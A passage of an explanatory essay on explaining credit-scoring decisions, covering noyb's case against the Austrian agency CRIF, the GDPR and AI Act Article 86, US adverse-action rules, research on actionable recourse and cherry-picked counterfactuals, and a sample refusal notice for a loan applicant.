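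These averages are weaker evidence about the formula than they look. If noyb calculated all six from the same scores, roughly two-thirds or more of those scores must have been men's, because otherwise the regional averages would be higher. The volunteers were evidently not typical of the country. Younger people may also have more unpaid bills on file, in which case some of the 2.6 points reflects payment history. The press release is also inconsistent: its text lists age as the biggest influence, but Schrems, quoted a few lines later, attributes the scores mainly to address and calls the influence of age and gender minor.

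In a letter to its customers, CRIF called its method an excellent way to reduce the risk of default and wrote that neither the authority nor the courts had ever objected to its scoring procedure. The second claim is hard to reconcile with noyb's account of the 2021 decision, unless CRIF was counting only final decisions. But CRIF does not seem to dispute how little it knows, since according to noyb the company has said it has no information on income or assets.

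The evidence supports the claim that most of these scores use very few inputs. It does not show that the scores predict nothing, since age and address may well be related to missed payments on average. Testing whether the scores are predictive requires comparing them with people's finances. noyb began such a comparison with a professor of financial mathematics, and noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026) described it in January as almost complete.

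Courts and regulators have so far objected more to how credit agencies obtain and use inputs than to how few they use. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that credit agencies may not take data from publishers who collected it for marketing. The court does not object to scoring people without any information on how they pay, according to heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026). In a separate case about a refused energy contract, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that another agency, KSV1870, had rated a customer unlawfully. But its ban covers only the use of that customer's scores for automated decisions without consent. The authority also gave the companies four weeks to explain what they had done.

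In June 2026 noyb applied for an injunction against CRIF, and it plans a class action in which it expects each person to receive about €500. According to noyb's *Secret scoring*, part of CRIF's defence is that its scores are not "decisive" for the companies that buy them. If the courts accept this, CRIF will not need people's consent and, by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's reasoning, will not have to explain the scores either.

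Austria's social affairs ministry told parliament that it receives only isolated complaints about credit databases (Sozialministerium, 2025). But people who have never heard of CRIF are unlikely to complain about it.

### The AI Act and American lending law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about her and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess creditworthiness. It binds the company that uses the system, such as the phone operator, even if the decision isn't fully automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so CK would still have had to rely on the GDPR.

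Under the Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it postponed the provisions that determine which systems count as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only those systems. A refused borrower who invoked it in late 2026 could therefore expect the bank to reply that the right did not yet cover any system.

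In the United States, lenders have had a duty to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation that implements the Act, Regulation B, adds that it is not enough to tell her she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation goes into more detail:

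- The reasons must be factors that the scoring system actually used.
- The lender has to name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

An American lender that used the loan table could refuse an applicant with a debt and no job (J=0, D=1) and truthfully give "employment" and "existing debt" as its reasons. But if the lender approves only scores of at least 0.70, and she pays off the debt and reapplies, she will score 0.60 and be refused again. The first notice would have met the legal standard without telling her that she had to both get a job and pay off the debt.

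### Reasons that nobody can act on

A list of reasons is even less use when the person can't change any of them. A young man whom an agency has scored on his age, sex and address can understand the explanation perfectly well, but about all he can do is move house or get older. If noyb's average of 2.6 points a year applied to him, gaining 50 points would take 19 years. (An American lender could not use his sex at all, and the law restricts how it uses age.)

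The computer scientist Berk Ustun and his colleagues have studied this problem since 2019, when he, Spangher and Liu published *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They specify how each feature can change. For instance, income can go up or down, but age can only rise. A program then finds the easiest set of changes that would reverse the decision, or proves that none exists.

One experiment used records of 30,000 credit-card customers to train a series of models, with a penalty that pushed each model to use fewer features than the last. The error rate barely changed. With a small penalty, everyone the model refused had some way to win approval. As the penalty increased, fewer people did, because the models had dropped features that people could change. Using fewer inputs made the models easier to read but directly disadvantaged the people being assessed.

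Ustun returned to the subject with Kothari, Kulynych and Weng in *Prediction without Preclusion* (2024), which calls a prediction fixed if nothing the person can do will alter it. Their test begins with the reachable set R(x), which contains every combination of features that a person with features x could attain. A refusal is fixed if

f(x′) < t for every x′ in R(x),

where f is the model's score and t is the threshold for approval. The test needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model, and with a few yes-or-no features it takes no time at all.

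| What the applicant with a debt and no job can change | Scores she can reach | Result at a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50, 0.60, 0.60, 0.90 | Approval is possible |
| Only the job | 0.50, 0.60 | Fixed refusal |
| Only the debt | 0.50, 0.60 | Fixed refusal |
| Neither | 0.50 | Fixed refusal |

Whether the applicant can pay off the debt depends on its size and on what else she owns, which the bank did not record. So the bank can't always tell from its inputs whether a refusal is permanent.

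Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, again with Ustun, apply this reasoning to lenders' notices in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). Many companies run SHAP or a similar method and list the features with the largest shares as their reasons. They propose instead ranking each feature by the probability that changing it would get the person approved. For the applicant with a debt and no job, SHAP gives each feature a share of −0.075, so both would appear on the list. But both have a responsiveness of zero, because changing either one alone still leaves her at 0.60. A lender that saw the two zeros would at least know to add a sentence to its list of reasons.

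### Choosing which true explanation to give

When several changes to an applicant's details would each reverse a decision, a company can choose which of these counterfactuals to mention. Bordt and colleagues had warned that explanations are unreliable when the two sides have opposing interests. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) formally defines one version of this problem. Under its definition, a company must have a stated way of ranking counterfactuals, such as preferring those that change the fewest features, and it cherry-picks if it gives the applicant any counterfactual except the top-ranked one.

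In their example, a loan model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have approved five changed versions of her application.

| Changed version | Features changed | Distance from her |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
| €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| €35,000, male, aged 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| €30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
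| €30,000, male, permanent job, aged 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

If the lender ranks by the number of changes, it gives her the first version, and she learns that her sex counted against her. A lender that wants to hide this can announce afterwards that it ranks by distance. It then gives her the second version, and she learns only that she should have earned €1,000 more, held a permanent job and been a year older.

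The switch is hard to challenge because distance is a reasonable criterion, but one more candidate could undo it. Hinns and colleagues scale each number by its range among the candidates, so adding a sixth, a man with an income of €45,000 but otherwise like her, would widen the income range. The first version would then be at a distance of 1.01 and the second still at 1.02, so the lender would have to reveal that her sex mattered.

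Hinns and colleagues also tested how well an outside auditor could detect cherry-picking. On the usual measures of quality, honest explanations often differed more from one another than from cherry-picked ones, so an auditor could not tell the two apart statistically. Even full access to the procedure did not reliably help. They recommend requiring companies to standardise the procedure and make it reproducible, instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A company following the CJEU's suggestion could truthfully describe how different data would have changed the result and still leave out the difference the person most needed to know about.

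When a model has very few inputs, the company can list every counterfactual, and a regulator could require it to do so. At a threshold of 0.70, the applicant with a debt and no job has only one, which is to get a job and clear the debt. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.55, she has three (get a job, clear the debt, or do both).

### A notice for a refused applicant

A bank that used the loan table could tell this applicant almost everything about its rule, but it would have more difficulty giving her an error rate. If the score of 0.50 is accurate, half the applicants with her answers would repay. That is the relevant figure for her, because the 90% repayment rate among approved borrowers describes other people. The bank can know this figure only from loans it made before it began refusing such applicants, since people who don't get a loan never show whether they would have repaid it.

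The notice should also avoid implying that a job or the absence of debt causes people to repay. If the bank has compared its model with equally accurate models, it could add whether they would all have refused her. Without that comparison, a truthful notice might read as follows.

> The bank has refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The program used two facts about you: you do not have a steady job, and you have existing debt. It estimates the chance that an applicant will repay at 90% for people with a steady job and no debt, 60% for people with both or neither, and 50% for people with debt and no steady job, like you. The bank approves applicants at 70% or above, so under this rule it would approve you only if you had a steady job and no debt. If you changed just one of these, your estimate would be 60% and the bank would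 refuse you again. The bank may change the rule before you next apply. The estimates come from loans the bank made before it adopted this rule, and they describe groups of people. About half the applicants with your answers would repay, and the program cannot determine whether you are one of them. About one in ten of the applicants the bank approves does not repay. The program did not use your income, your savings, your health, the size of your debt, how long you have been without a steady job, or any help you could get from family. The estimates do not show that finding a job or clearing a debt would itself make you more likely to repay. If either fact about you is wrong, or if you think the bank should consider something else, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.
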